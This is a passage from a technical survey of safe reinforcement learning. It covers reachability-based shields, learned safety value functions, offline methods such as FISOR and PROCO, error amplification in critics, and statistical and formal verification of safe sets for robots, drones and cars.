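where $T$ is the length of the look-ahead. From these states, the backup policy arrives safely within $T$ and then stays in the base set for good. Nobody has to verify the learned network separately, since a simulation from the current state shows whether it succeeds from there. A badly trained network makes the certified set smaller but not less safe.

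At each decision, the method simulates the backup policy and calculates how each action would change the safety margins along the simulated path. It permits only actions under which no margin shrinks too fast relative to its size, and executes the permitted action closest to the one proposed. The backup policy's action is always permitted, so this optimization always has a solution.

Yun and colleagues prove that any task policy, trained or untrained, stays safe at every sampled moment if it starts in a certified state and acts through this layer. Under further conditions, including smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate, it also stays safe between samples. The layer permits the best safe policy overall only if the backup policy certifies it, and the theorems don't guarantee that training will find the best policy the layer permits.

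The proof requires a known model without random disturbances. One simulated trajectory can therefore replace an enclosure, but the result doesn't cover the car with uncertain brakes. The safety theorem assumes that the constraints hold at every moment of the simulated path, while the program checks only a finite number of points.

The largest test system was a simulated quadrotor with 10 state variables, which had to follow a vertical loop while staying below a ceiling that the loop crossed. All 10,000 test episodes, run with ten separately trained policies, were safe. The learned backup policy recovered from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one, and the drone's average position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. In a three-variable driving task with a longer look-ahead, the certified set covered 98% of the grid solution on the slice Yun and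 colleagues compared.

PS2-RL handles ten variables, which is more than a grid solver can handle but fewer than the 12 in Shao and colleagues' provable method. Its advance is reaching this size with the full dynamics and without a predefined family of trajectories. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, constraints that depend on perception, and hardware tests to future work.

### Where the error bounds come from

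A proof based on enclosures holds only if the real errors stay within the assumed bounds. For the model racing car, Kochdumper and colleagues chose bounds just large enough for their mathematical model to explain all the data recorded from the car, including errors of up to 6 centimetres in its measured position. A worn tyre or a wet floor could cause errors beyond these bounds.

Wider bounds on disturbances are safer but restrict the agent more. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, therefore update the bounds during flight. A regression model predicts the mean and standard deviation of the coming disturbances from recent states, actions and disturbances. The shield then recomputes its zonotopes, assuming the disturbances will stay within three standard deviations of the mean. In the test, a small real drone flew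 through a narrowing canyon, where air from its rotors bounced off the walls. Hadjiloizou and colleagues report that the shield restricted the drone's learning controller less than fixed worst-case bounds would have, without making the drone unsafe.

But Gaussian noise will almost certainly exceed three standard deviations at some point in a long run, so the guarantee is only statistical. One larger gust needn't cause a crash, because the enclosure allows for unfavorable disturbances at every step. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say that the method doesn't cover abrupt events such as a person pushing the drone.

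The same change is happening in policies that use camera images. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) propagates zonotopes through a robot's policy network to enclose the actions the robot might take if the camera has moved. The bound limits how far the actions can change, and it holds with a chosen probability for camera positions drawn from a given distribution. It does not establish that the actions are safe.

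### Obstacles and computing time

The robot also needs the positions of the obstacles. Selim and colleagues assume that obstacles stand still and that the robot senses all of them instantly and accurately. If its sensors have a limited range, that range must be at least the robot's stopping distance. For traffic, Kochdumper and colleagues use a tool that computes every position other vehicles could reach while obeying the traffic rules, so the proof doesn't cover drivers who break those rules, for example by running a red light.

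Finally, the answer has to arrive in time. The published times per decision are:

| Method | System | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Cart with pole | 27 ms |
| | Car | 58 ms |
| | Drone, 12 state variables | 220 ms |
| Selim and colleagues | Point mass, 4 state variables | 30 ms |
| | Quadrotor | 60 ms |
| | Hexarotor in wind | 72 ms |
| Kochdumper and colleagues | Model racing car, 5 state variables | 140 ms |
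| | Car in traffic, 4 state variables | 43 ms |
| | Quadrotor in a vertical plane, 6 state variables | 4 ms |
| Yun and colleagues | Car-like vehicle, 3 state variables | 0.3 ms |
| | Quadrotor, 10 state variables | 0.6 ms |

These figures come from different computers and measure different work. Kochdumper and colleagues' figures cover only the optimization, because they computed the enclosures beforehand, up to 256 per system. Computing the enclosures takes time proportional to the fifth power of the number of state variables, so doubling that number multiplies the time by 32. The number of stored sets can grow exponentially, although variables such as position, which don't affect how a car moves, need no sets of their own. Yun and colleagues used a data-centre graphics card and simulated a single path without uncertainty.

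A car moving at 20 m/s travels 2.8 metres during a 140-millisecond calculation. Kochdumper and colleagues describe how to account for this delay in the proof. The shield reserves a fixed time for its calculation, first computes where the system could be when that time is up, and starts the enclosure from there. If the calculation overruns, the system continues with its previous safe plan or performs a fail-safe manoeuvre.

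## What training costs in samples and violations

A learned safety value is quick to look up and needs no equations for the dynamics. However, training it takes more networks, settings and environment steps than ordinary reinforcement learning, and usually also requires examples of the failures that the finished agent should avoid.

### Extra networks, settings and steps

RCRL trains four networks, while an ordinary actor-critic algorithm trains two. It also needs a discount factor for the safety value and a cap on the multiplier. A bad setting can ruin training; RESPO, for example, was sensitive to one of its learning rates.

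Designers also have to choose training states that make the critic accurate near the boundary. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) draws 40% of its training states from near the current boundary, 15% from near obstacles, 15% from near the target and 30% from the whole state space. It also corrects the boundary with a separate, lower learning rate and an extra penalty term. This sampling requires a simulator that can start from any state.

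Many data sets record only whether a failure occurred, not a graded margin such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the designer has to make up values for the constraint signal $h$.

RESPO's nine million training steps would take 50 hours on a robot that acts 50 times a second. Li and colleagues trained Safe Score Matching, a newer method, on a simulated quadrotor with four to six times fewer steps than RAC and RESPO. Training took about one hour, compared with 2.5 hours for RESPO, the fastest of the other methods. In the Safety-Gymnasium tests, Safe Score Matching's violations peaked within the first 100,000 steps, or about 33 minutes at 50 steps a second. These violations hardly matter in a simulator, but they might destroy a physical robot.

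Some of this work has to be repeated when the surroundings change. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* notes that a rearranged warehouse requires a new value function even though the robot's dynamics are the same. The paper instead uses one network that takes the obstacle layout as an input. This network must fit a whole family of safety problems, so some error is unavoidable.

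### Why the boundary is hard to learn safely

Suppose a car has only braked gently, so its recordings don't show whether its brakes can manage 8 m/s² or only 4. At 20 m/s it needs 25 metres to stop in the first case and 50 in the second, so the recordings can't be used to tell whether it can still stop 30 metres from a wall. A learner that must not crash in either case has to stay out of this state and never finds out whether it was safe, while a learner that tries it will crash if the brakes are weak.

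This suggests that finding the largest feasible set takes either real failures or a simulator. The argument holds for a learner that knows nothing about the dynamics, but engineers can often reject several of its premises.

An agent that doesn't need to find the largest safe set can train without failing if the designer already knows a small safe set and a controller that returns to it. The agent works outwards from that set, trying only actions after which it can still return, though it may never find all the safe states.

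Another premise is that the car can learn what happens near the wall only from experience there. It could instead test its brakes on an empty road and calculate the stopping distance. That calculation relies on a partial model, the assumption that the brakes work equally well everywhere, and it fails if the road is icy in front of the wall.

Smooth dynamics also let a learner draw conclusions about states it hasn't visited, but only nearby ones. Suppose a robot passed an obstacle with at least 0.2 metres to spare and came to rest in a safe place after 50 steps. If the dynamics widen the gap between two trajectories by at most 5% per step, the same actions also avoid the obstacle from any start within 1.7 centimetres of the original. At 10% per step, that distance shrinks to 1.7 millimetres.

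Finally, a team can collect failure data without real accidents. Because the designer defines $h$, the team can mark out an imaginary wall on an empty test track and record "collisions" with it. This works for obstacles but not for falls, because a robot can only learn how it tips over from real falls.

### What state-wise constrained policy optimization bounds

State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), the method of Zhao and colleagues, accepts that violations will occur during training and tries to limit them at every policy update. A separate constraint for each transition would be too expensive to enforce, so the method tracks the worst cost so far, $M_t$, and records only the increases:

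$$D_t=\max\{C_t-M_t,\,0\}$$

If the costs of four steps are 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the highest cost so far increases by 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0. These increases add up to 0.5, the worst cost. Writing the maximum as a sum makes it possible to adapt existing theory about how much a policy update can change an expected total.

Let $J_D(\pi)$ be the expected worst cost in an episode of $H$ steps under policy $\pi$. For any new policy $\pi'$, Zhao and colleagues prove that

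$$J_D(\pi')\le J_D(\pi)+\mathbb{E}\big[A_D(\hat s,a)+2(H+1)\,\epsilon\,D_{TV}(\hat s)\big]$$

The expectation sums over the states $\hat s$ (which include $M_t$) that the old policy visits in an episode, with actions from the new policy. $A_D$ is how much an action raises the expected worst cost compared with the old policy's usual behaviour. $D_{TV}$ measures how much the two policies differ in a state, and $\epsilon$ is the largest average size of $A_D$ in any state. At each update, the algorithm looks for the highest-reward policy that keeps an upper bound of this kind at or below a limit $w$.

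The guarantee therefore limits the next policy's *expected worst cost per episode* to $w$. If the cost is 0 or 1, this expected value is the probability of at least one violation in an episode. A limit of $w=0.01$ would then allow about 100 episodes with violations in 10,000 training episodes. With graded costs, the guarantee limits neither the number of violations nor the size of any single one.

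The bound is also loose. With $H=1{,}000$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and policies that differ by 0.07, the last term is 1.4 for a single state. If the cost is always 0 or 1, its expected maximum can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. A useful bound would require tiny updates. In practice, the algorithm estimates the condition from samples and keeps learning even when no nearby policy satisfies it, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real training runs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations can also occur after training. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to satisfy the limits with high probability instead of in expectation.

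### Recovery policies and the falls behind them

A more direct way to prevent violations during training is to let another controller take over before they happen. In *Learn With Imagination* (2023), a safety filter replaces unsafe actions during training, and the algorithm limits the "imaginary" violations that would have happened without the filter, so the policy should be safe once the filter is removed. The method needs a working filter from the start, which requires some prior knowledge of the dynamics.

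*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a recovery policy for walking robots. The designer defines a safe region around the upright pose in terms of height and tilt. The policy in training controls the robot inside this region, and the recovery policy steers the robot back when it leaves. The region grows during training.

Ordinary PPO isn't designed for data from a second policy, so SafeExplorer leaves the recovery policy's actions out of the policy update but still counts their consequences. It also trains the main policy to imitate only the successful recoveries. The table gives the number of falls in a full training run, averaged over ten random seeds. Training lasted 8 million steps for HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million for a simulated Go1, a commercial four-legged robot.

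| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, with falls from training the recovery policy | about 183 | about 18,800 | about 6,200 |

The last row follows from the ratios that Daneshmand and colleagues report. SafeExplorer reduced falls 255-fold, 43-fold and 21-fold compared with PPO, but only 21-fold, 2-fold and 2.8-fold when they added all the falls from training the recovery policy to a single run's total. Most of SafeExplorer's falls happened during that earlier training. With those falls included, both constrained methods had fewer falls than SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Ant, although they also earned less reward.

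The larger reductions apply if a recovery policy already exists, such as one an engineer built from a model. If the policy has to be trained, reusing it spreads the samples and violations from that training over several runs. The policy also has to be good, because in tests with a two-legged robot, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO.

### Learning the set from recordings

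Offline reinforcement learning causes no new failures during training because it learns only from recorded data, though Daneshmand and colleagues note that collecting those data caused failures. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) adapt the RCRL problem to offline learning. They consider RCRL's joint training unstable, so their method, FISOR, learns the feasible set, the reward values and the policy separately.

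**The feasible set.** FISOR trains $Q_h(s,a)$ towards the usual discounted target, in which the next state's value $V_h(s')$ should be the lowest $Q_h$ of any action in $s'$. Searching over all actions is risky, because the network may assign a falsely low value to an action that nobody has recorded. FISOR therefore fits $V_h$ to the recorded actions only, using a lopsided loss. With $u=Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)$,

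$$L(u)=\begin{cases}\tau\,u^2&\text{if }u\le 0\\(1-\tau)\,u^2&\text{if }u>0\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.9$, actions safer than the current estimate count nine times as much as more dangerous ones. If half the recorded actions in a state have $Q_h=-1$ and half have $+1$, the fitted value is $-0.8$, close to the minimum. With these two values, the fitted value is zero or below only if at least 10% of the recorded actions are safe, so a state where safe actions are rare may be classed as unsafe.

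This threshold depends on the scale of $h$. The benchmark data record only costs, so Zheng and colleagues had to choose values for $h$. They set $h=-1$ at allowed states and $h=25$ at failures because they found that training works best when the average safety value is near zero. If the unsafe actions lead to a crash at the next step and $\gamma=0.99$, about 73% of the recorded actions must now be safe. The large value at failures also helps the critic detect crashes from farther away. By the earlier formula for a certain crash, the critic misses it only when it is 325 or more steps away, compared with 69 or more when $h=+1$ at failures.

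A mirror-image loss trains the reward values $Q_r$ and $V_r$, again using only recorded actions. These values ignore the constraint, so they can credit an action with reward that the agent would reach by crossing a hazard.

**The policy.** A diffusion policy imitates the recorded actions, each with a weight

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}e^{3(Q_r-V_r)}\ \text{ if }Q_h(s,a)\le 0,\ \text{otherwise }0&\text{in feasible states}\\e^{-5(Q_h-V_h)}&\text{in infeasible states}\end{cases}$$

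When deployed, the policy proposes 16 actions and executes the one with the lowest $Q_h$. A million training steps take about 45 minutes.

Of seven methods, only FISOR stayed within the cost limit in all 26 benchmark tasks. The limit was an average of 10 per episode in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 in the others. FISOR's cost was zero to two decimal places in only seven tasks, and it averaged about 9 in the harder of two tasks where a car pushes a box. Safety also reduced reward. On eight tasks with simple robots, FISOR scored an average of 0.39, compared with 0.72 for plain imitation of the data, whose cost was over ten times the limit.

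When Zheng and colleagues gave infeasible states zero weight, so that the agent did not learn what to do in them, the cost in one goal-reaching task rose from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit. Replacing the worst-violation value with a total-cost value made the estimated infeasible region too large, and a car's score for running fast fell from 0.73 to $-0.33$.

### Generating failures that nobody recorded

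FISOR can't learn which states are unsafe if the data contain no failures. With $h=-1$ at every recorded state, the safety value is $-1$ everywhere, and the policy maximizes reward without regard to safety. Such data are common because a careful operator stops a robot just before it hits something. The last recorded state then satisfies the constraint, even though the robot would have hit something if the operator hadn't stopped it.

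Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, deleted the unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium data sets. FISOR, trained on the remaining data, exceeded the cost limit of 10 in every task, with an average cost of 107. When they restored a random 10% of the unsafe data, the average was still about seven times the limit, so FISOR apparently needs more unsafe data than that to stay within it.

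Their method, PROCO, generates the missing failures as follows:

1. Train seven networks to predict the next state from the recorded data, and keep the best five.
2. Give a language model a description of the constraint and ask it to write a short program that flags unsafe states, erring on the side of caution.
3. Test the program on 100 real unsafe samples and on the safe data. It should flag all of the former and 10% to 30% of the latter. If it doesn't, return the results to the language model, up to ten times.
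4. From recorded states, simulate one step ahead with slightly random actions, and keep the steps that lead to flagged states.
5. Train the safety value on the real and simulated steps together. For simulated steps, use the worst of the predicted next states.
6. Train the reward values and the policy on the real data only.

In one task, the robot had to stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards. The language model's first program used this distance for hazards and flagged only 2% of the safe data. Increasing the distance to 0.6 metres and widening the margin around pillars raised the share flagged to 40%. The final program used 0.45 metres.

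The caution makes up for errors in the learned model. Xue and colleagues prove that the method identifies all doomed states for $\gamma$ close enough to 1 if one of the predictions is always correct and every doomed state leads to failure within a fixed number of steps. Learned models are rarely that accurate. A second bound shows that the possible error grows with the number of steps to failure, and flagging states just outside the real failure set reduces that number.

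With PROCO, FISOR met the limit in 15 of the 17 tasks, and its average cost fell from 107 to 6. Its average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded return and 1 is the best. Its average reward was only 0.09 across the 12 navigation tasks, so the agents were safe partly because they accomplished little.

PROCO also still used real failures, though only 100 per task, to check the program. Without feedback to the language model, it met the limit in only 8 tasks. For a task in which a car presses buttons, the extra computation took at most 0.81 hours, compared with 1.88 hours for training the policy. Learning the model took 0.58 hours on one graphics card, writing the program took at most 0.20, and the simulated steps took 0.03.

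### Emergency swerves on a slippery road

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use offline learning for a car that suddenly has to avoid a stationary obstacle. They consider a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, where a car travelling at 15 m/s needs about 38 metres to brake to a stop. Swerving takes less room but can send the car into a spin. Their $h$ therefore combines the distance between the car and the obstacle, both modelled as rectangles, with a measure of the car's stability.

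Five professional drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a production car. Jiang and colleagues mirrored and shifted the recordings to obtain 4.4 million samples, and about 35% of the resulting trajectories contain collisions. The drivers themselves may have collided less often than that, because shifting an obstacle in a recording can turn a near miss into a collision.

From these data they learned a safety value function of six state variables, using the same kind of asymmetric loss as FISOR. Training ran for 8 million iterations with 4,096 samples each, so it used each sample about 7,400 times on average. In the learned set, the unsafe zone in front of the obstacle gets longer as the car goes faster, as it should.

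The driving policy learned by trial and error in a simulator, which avoided further risk to drivers. Its cost at each step was zero inside the learned safe set and rose to at most 1 outside it. A PID-controlled multiplier enforced a limit of 1 on the expected discounted total cost per episode. This again constrains only average cost, although the cost now rises before a crash. If a car starts in a doomed state and spends ten steps there at full cost before crashing, the discounted total is 9.6, so the limit would still allow this in about one episode in ten.

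Jiang and colleagues compared three versions in simulation, with ten random seeds:

| Version | No collision | Reached the target beyond the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned safety value, PID-controlled multiplier | 100% | 100% |
| Present $h$ only, PID-controlled multiplier | 100% | 70% |
| Learned safety value, ordinary multiplier | 100% | 90% |

No version hit the obstacle, so these tests don't show that the learned value prevents collisions. It may help the car stay on the road and straighten out afterwards, but a difference of 30 percentage points over ten seeds is weak evidence.

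Jiang and colleagues then tested the policy in the real car on a slippery track at about 15 m/s, with electronic stability control switched off. They compared it with a conventional controller that planned a collision-free path and followed it. Both avoided the obstacle. The learned policy steered by at most 5.0 degrees, against 11.3 for the conventional controller, and its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, against 1.24. They report only one such comparison, which shows that a policy trained this way can work on a real car but not how often it would fail.

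## How far a learned feasible set can be trusted

Suppose a safety critic gives a state the value $-0.2$. To conclude that the agent will never fail from there, a designer has to accept five premises:

1. The constraint $h$ is above 0 in every situation that counts as a failure.
2. The simulator or the recorded data match the world in which the agent will act.
3. Training converged to the true safety value.
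4. The network's error at this state is less than 0.2.
5. The agent will follow the policy whose value the critic learned.

If any of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, and nothing in the number $-0.2$ reveals the problem.

### The constraint and the simulator

A wrong $h$ is the hardest of these faults to catch, because every check described below assumes that $h$ is correct. The $h$ that Chen and colleagues chose for the humanoid G1 covers only falls and flying balls, so a G1 that stays upright while its arm hits a bystander never violates the constraint. Learned definitions of failure add further errors. The vision-language model, for example, missed 44% of failures. The remedy is to look for harms that $h$ leaves out and to define failure more broadly than necessary, although this rules out some safe states and reduces the agent's reward.

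A mismatch between simulator and world is easier to measure. The best $\lambda$-Reachability critic had a false-safe rate of 0.2% on flat ground in simulation and 20.3% on the real robot. One remedy is to train with a margin for such differences, as Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) do in *ConDR*. Their method modifies DeepReach, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the value equally, by training the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality with a margin $\epsilon$ on the cautious side. They prove that if the network has this margin everywhere, it classifies no doomed state as safe even when the model's error changes the predicted rate of change of $V$ by up to $\epsilon$.

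One test used two simulated aircraft, one pursuing the other. The pursuer flew faster and the evader slower than the evader's safety filter assumed, by the same fraction. Collision rates stayed level until that fraction roughly equalled $\epsilon$, the mismatch assumed in training, then rose. With $\epsilon=0$, the filter failed almost as early as DeepReach's. The overlap between the learned and the true unsafe set shrank roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$. A designer also has to guess the size of the mismatch before training.

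### Convergence

The convergence proofs for these critics mostly cover finite tables of values, as Rao and colleagues state for theirs. Ganai and colleagues therefore consider it an open challenge to verify that values learned by reinforcement learning are valid solutions of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. A low training loss isn't enough, because DeepReach found a physically impossible solution for a vertical drone despite having a low loss.

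Comparing networks trained from different random seeds exposes some failures. In the three-variable aircraft problem, four of five ConDR runs classified no doomed states as safe, while the fifth misclassified about 0.45% of them. Training several networks takes several times as much computation as training one, and the comparison can't expose an error that all the runs share, such as the bias from discounting.

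### How small errors add up

Even after convergence, a network satisfies its Bellman equation only approximately. Let $\hat V$ be the network's function, $T$ the discounted safety update and $V_\gamma$ its exact solution. Suppose $\hat V$ and $T\hat V$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at any state. Because the update is a contraction with factor $\gamma$,

$$\lVert\hat V-V_\gamma\rVert\;\le\;\lVert\hat V-T\hat V\rVert+\lVert T\hat V-TV_\gamma\rVert\;\le\;\varepsilon+\gamma\,\lVert\hat V-V_\gamma\rVert$$

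and therefore

$$\lVert\hat V-V_\gamma\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a one-step error of 0.01 allows a value error of 1, which is half the range if $h$ runs from $-1$ to $+1$. At $\gamma=0.999$, the same one-step error allows a value error of 10, which is larger than the whole range, so the bound is uninformative.

The earlier example of a certain crash shows that the amplification is real. Again $h$ is $-1$ until the crash and $+1$ at the crash, $k$ steps away. If the network's value is 0.01 too low at every step relative to its own target, these errors accumulate on the way back from the crash:

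$$\hat V=2\gamma^k-1-0.01\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{k+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

| Discount factor | Exact critic misses the crash from | Critic with one-step errors of 0.01 misses it from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 41 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 87 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 98 steps |

Raising the discount factor reduces the bias from discounting but magnifies the network's error. With a persistent error of 0.01, the network cannot detect a crash 99 steps away at any discount factor, because the accumulated errors cancel the whole signal.

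This is the worst case. Errors that vary in sign partly cancel if the critic evaluates a fixed policy, but they cancel less if it takes the minimum over actions, because the lowest estimate tends to belong to an action whose danger the network underestimates. With ten equally dangerous actions and random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest estimate is on average 0.015 too low.

Looking further ahead along recorded trajectories also limits how much errors are amplified. With both parameters at 0.99, $\lambda$-Reachability has a contraction factor of about 0.5, so an error of 0.01 relative to the multi-step target can grow only to about 0.02. The method requires trajectories recorded from the policy being evaluated.

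Without a discount, a small one-step error may not bound the error in the value. In the earlier parked-car example, a value that was wrong by 13 satisfied the undiscounted equation exactly. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) gives a related example for accumulated costs, in which the system decays towards rest. The equation's error can be made arbitrarily small everywhere, but it shrinks so slowly near the rest point that it adds up to infinity along a trajectory. A finite time horizon $T$ avoids this because an error rate of at most $\delta$ adds up to at most $\delta T$.

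### An accurate value with an unsafe policy

A critic that classifies states well can still be unreliable for choosing actions. Tabbara (2025) points out in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* that the learned value at a state may differ from the outcome of following the learned safe policy from that state.

In the ConDR experiments, Givens and colleagues removed the part of the loss that keeps the network from labeling safe states unsafe, and it then labeled every state unsafe. Its false-safe rate was zero, yet the aircraft collided in 34.8% of runs, compared with 17.8% without a filter. The filter steers by the gradient of $V$, and this network's gradients were evidently useless.

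The complete method shows a milder version of this problem. In a six-variable form of the aircraft problem, it misclassified only 0.06% of doomed states as safe. Yet in runs starting from states that the exact solution confirmed as safe, its filter allowed collisions 7.8% of the time against a learned worst-case pursuer, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach's filter and 16.0% without a filter. The false-safe rate therefore can't be used as an estimate of the failure rate.

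The deployed policy may also differ from the evaluated one because RCRL adds random variation to its actions during training but not during deployment, and because any further training changes the policy. Testing the complete system that will run addresses this. Tabbara does so for a filter by deriving the guarantee for the combined policy, which switches between the task controller and the learned safe policy. This gives up part of a filter's main advantage, because each new task controller needs a new test.

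### A stricter threshold

The usual way to guard against errors in the critic is to add a margin $m$, requiring $\hat V(s)\le -m$ instead of $\hat V(s)\le 0$. It is hard to choose an $m$ at least as large as the biggest error without knowing the true value function.

For a finite horizon $T$, Givens and colleagues prove that a margin of $\delta T$ is enough if the network never violates the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality on the unsafe side by more than $\delta$. They estimate $\delta$ from 200,000 random states and times. With 99.9% confidence, the estimate holds on at least 99% of the sampled region. The rest may contain errors of any size, so they don't call the result a formal certificate.

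The table shows the estimates and the share of the state space that each method treats as unsafe after the correction.

| State variables | DeepReach, $\delta$ | DeepReach, unsafe share | ConDR, $\delta$ | ConDR, unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.018 | 11.6% | 0.004 | 9.7% |
| 6 | 0.056 | 12.9% | 0.033 | 9.4% |
| 9 | 0.083 | 37.9% | 0.054 | 24.7% |
| 13 | 0.231 | 12.4% | 0.158 | 7.1% |

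The true shares are 8.6% for three variables and 7.4% for six. Nobody knows them for the larger systems. DeepReach loses more partly because it needs twice the margin for the same $\delta$. It needs the larger margin because its value can also fall below the current $h$, which ConDR's network prevents by construction.

A fixed threshold applies the margin needed for the worst error at every state. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold while the system runs, by comparing the value at each state with the updated value after the next observation. This method intervenes less often than a filter that is always cautious. But its guarantee only limits the average rate of actions that are unsafe according to the *learned* value function, so the agent can crash without violating the guarantee if the function wrongly classifies the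 actions leading to the crash as safe.

### Verification by simulation

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, leave the network's equation aside and check outcomes. Their procedure is:

1. Choose a candidate safe set, such as all states with $\hat V(s)\le -m$.
2. Draw $N$ random states from it.
3. Simulate the learned safe policy from each state and count the failures, $k$.
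4. Find an $\epsilon$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\big[F\le k\big]\le\beta$$

Here $F$ is the number of failures among $N$ random states if a share $\epsilon$ of the set is unsafe, and it follows a binomial distribution. With $k=0$ the condition is $(1-\epsilon)^N\le\beta$. When the condition holds, at most a share $\epsilon$ of the candidate set is unsafe, with confidence $1-\beta$.

Lin and Bansal derive this bound in two ways. *Scenario optimization* imposes a requirement on random samples instead of on all possible cases. *Conformal prediction* ranks the errors on held-out samples to bound the error on the next sample. Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimization, so a designer gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

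The formula doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so the method is practical for problems with too many variables for a grid. On a nine-variable problem with three vehicles, lowering the guaranteed level of safety from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the verified share of the state space from 56% to 81%. For a six-variable rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, no threshold gave a 99.99% guarantee. After the network was retrained on simulated outcomes, 19% of the state space was verified at that level. These results use a confidence parameter of $\beta=10^{-16}$, at which a 99.99% guarantee takes about 370,000 simulated runs even if none of them fails.

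The guarantee covers a share of states, but an agent doesn't visit states at random. A task policy that repeatedly triggers its safety filter spends much of its time at the boundary of the learned set, where the critic's errors tend to be. It may therefore enter the 0.01% of states outside the guarantee far more often than one time in 10,000. The simulations also relied on the dynamics model being correct, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

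Later methods build on the same kind of statistics. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) deals with robots that must infer what people nearby intend to do. Testing the whole system counts rare inference errors as failures of the safety filter, which makes the filter needlessly cautious. The paper instead verifies and uses the filter only in the region where the inference is expected to be reliable. In simulated encounters between a vehicle and a pedestrian, this certified a considerably more permissive filter than the standard method, but the guarantee doesn't extend outside that region. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) computes an inner and an outer estimate of the safe region and generates new training states between them, where the policy's safety is uncertain.

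### What 1,500 safe episodes prove

Ordinary testing follows the same formula. If a policy completes $N$ independent episodes without failure, its failure rate $p$ satisfies $(1-p)^N\ge 0.05$ with 95% confidence, or roughly $p\le 3/N$. For 1,500 episodes the upper limit is 0.2%, and a single failure raises it to about 0.32%. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure.

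An upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate per episode can still allow frequent accidents. At 50 steps a second, an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds, so all 1,500 episodes last a little over eight hours. A robot that works eight hours a day runs for the equivalent of 1,440 episodes, and at the upper limit it would fail about three times a day.

The limit also applies only to the tested conditions. If 1% of the test episodes took place on ice, the failure rate on ice could still be 20%. If none did, the tests place no limit on failures there. The limit also doesn't carry over to another training run of the same algorithm, as the one bad JointSAC run on the hopping robot suggests. If a team retrains its agent after each failure and reuses the same starting states until all of them pass, the episodes no longer count as independent tests.

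Finally, the episode has to be long enough to include any crash that is already unavoidable. Chen and colleagues label a state as safe if the robot hasn't failed by the end of the recording, and they acknowledge that such labels can be biased.

### Proving a bound for the whole network

A formal proof can cover every state in a region, including those that testing would miss. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and numerical conditions. The solver searches for any state and time at which the network violates its equation by more than a chosen amount. If it proves that none exists, the true value lies within a known distance of the network's value everywhere in the region. If it finds a counterexample, the method trains the network further on nearby states and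 runs the solver again.

A demonstration on the double integrator used a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons to compute a forward reachable set. The solver certified an error of at most 0.30 in 1,367 seconds. For a bound of 0.27, it found a counterexample in 22 seconds, then certified the bound in 2,735 seconds after the network was retrained. Certifying 0.243 took 5,537 seconds, so each 10% tightening roughly doubled the time. Further training couldn't reach the next target, 0.2187.

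The result is sound but loose. The certified error is about half the depth of the function that defines the starting set, which goes down only to $-0.5$. The proof also doesn't scale to the networks in use. ConDR's networks have three layers of 512 neurons, and Solanki and colleagues say their solver limits network size in practice. For larger systems, enclosures that are valid by construction or a trusted backup controller look more promising than a proof about the critic.

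### A limit on learning "always"

All the evidence so far concerns a finite number of steps, while the reachability constraint requires safety forever. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that no algorithm can close this gap in general. Their result covers goals in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and rests on these assumptions:

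- The environment has finitely many states and actions. Its transition probabilities are unknown and may be arbitrarily small.
- The learner may try any action in any state as often as it likes, which is more freedom than a real agent has.
- For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ the designer picks, it must return a policy whose probability of success is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, with confidence $1-\delta$.
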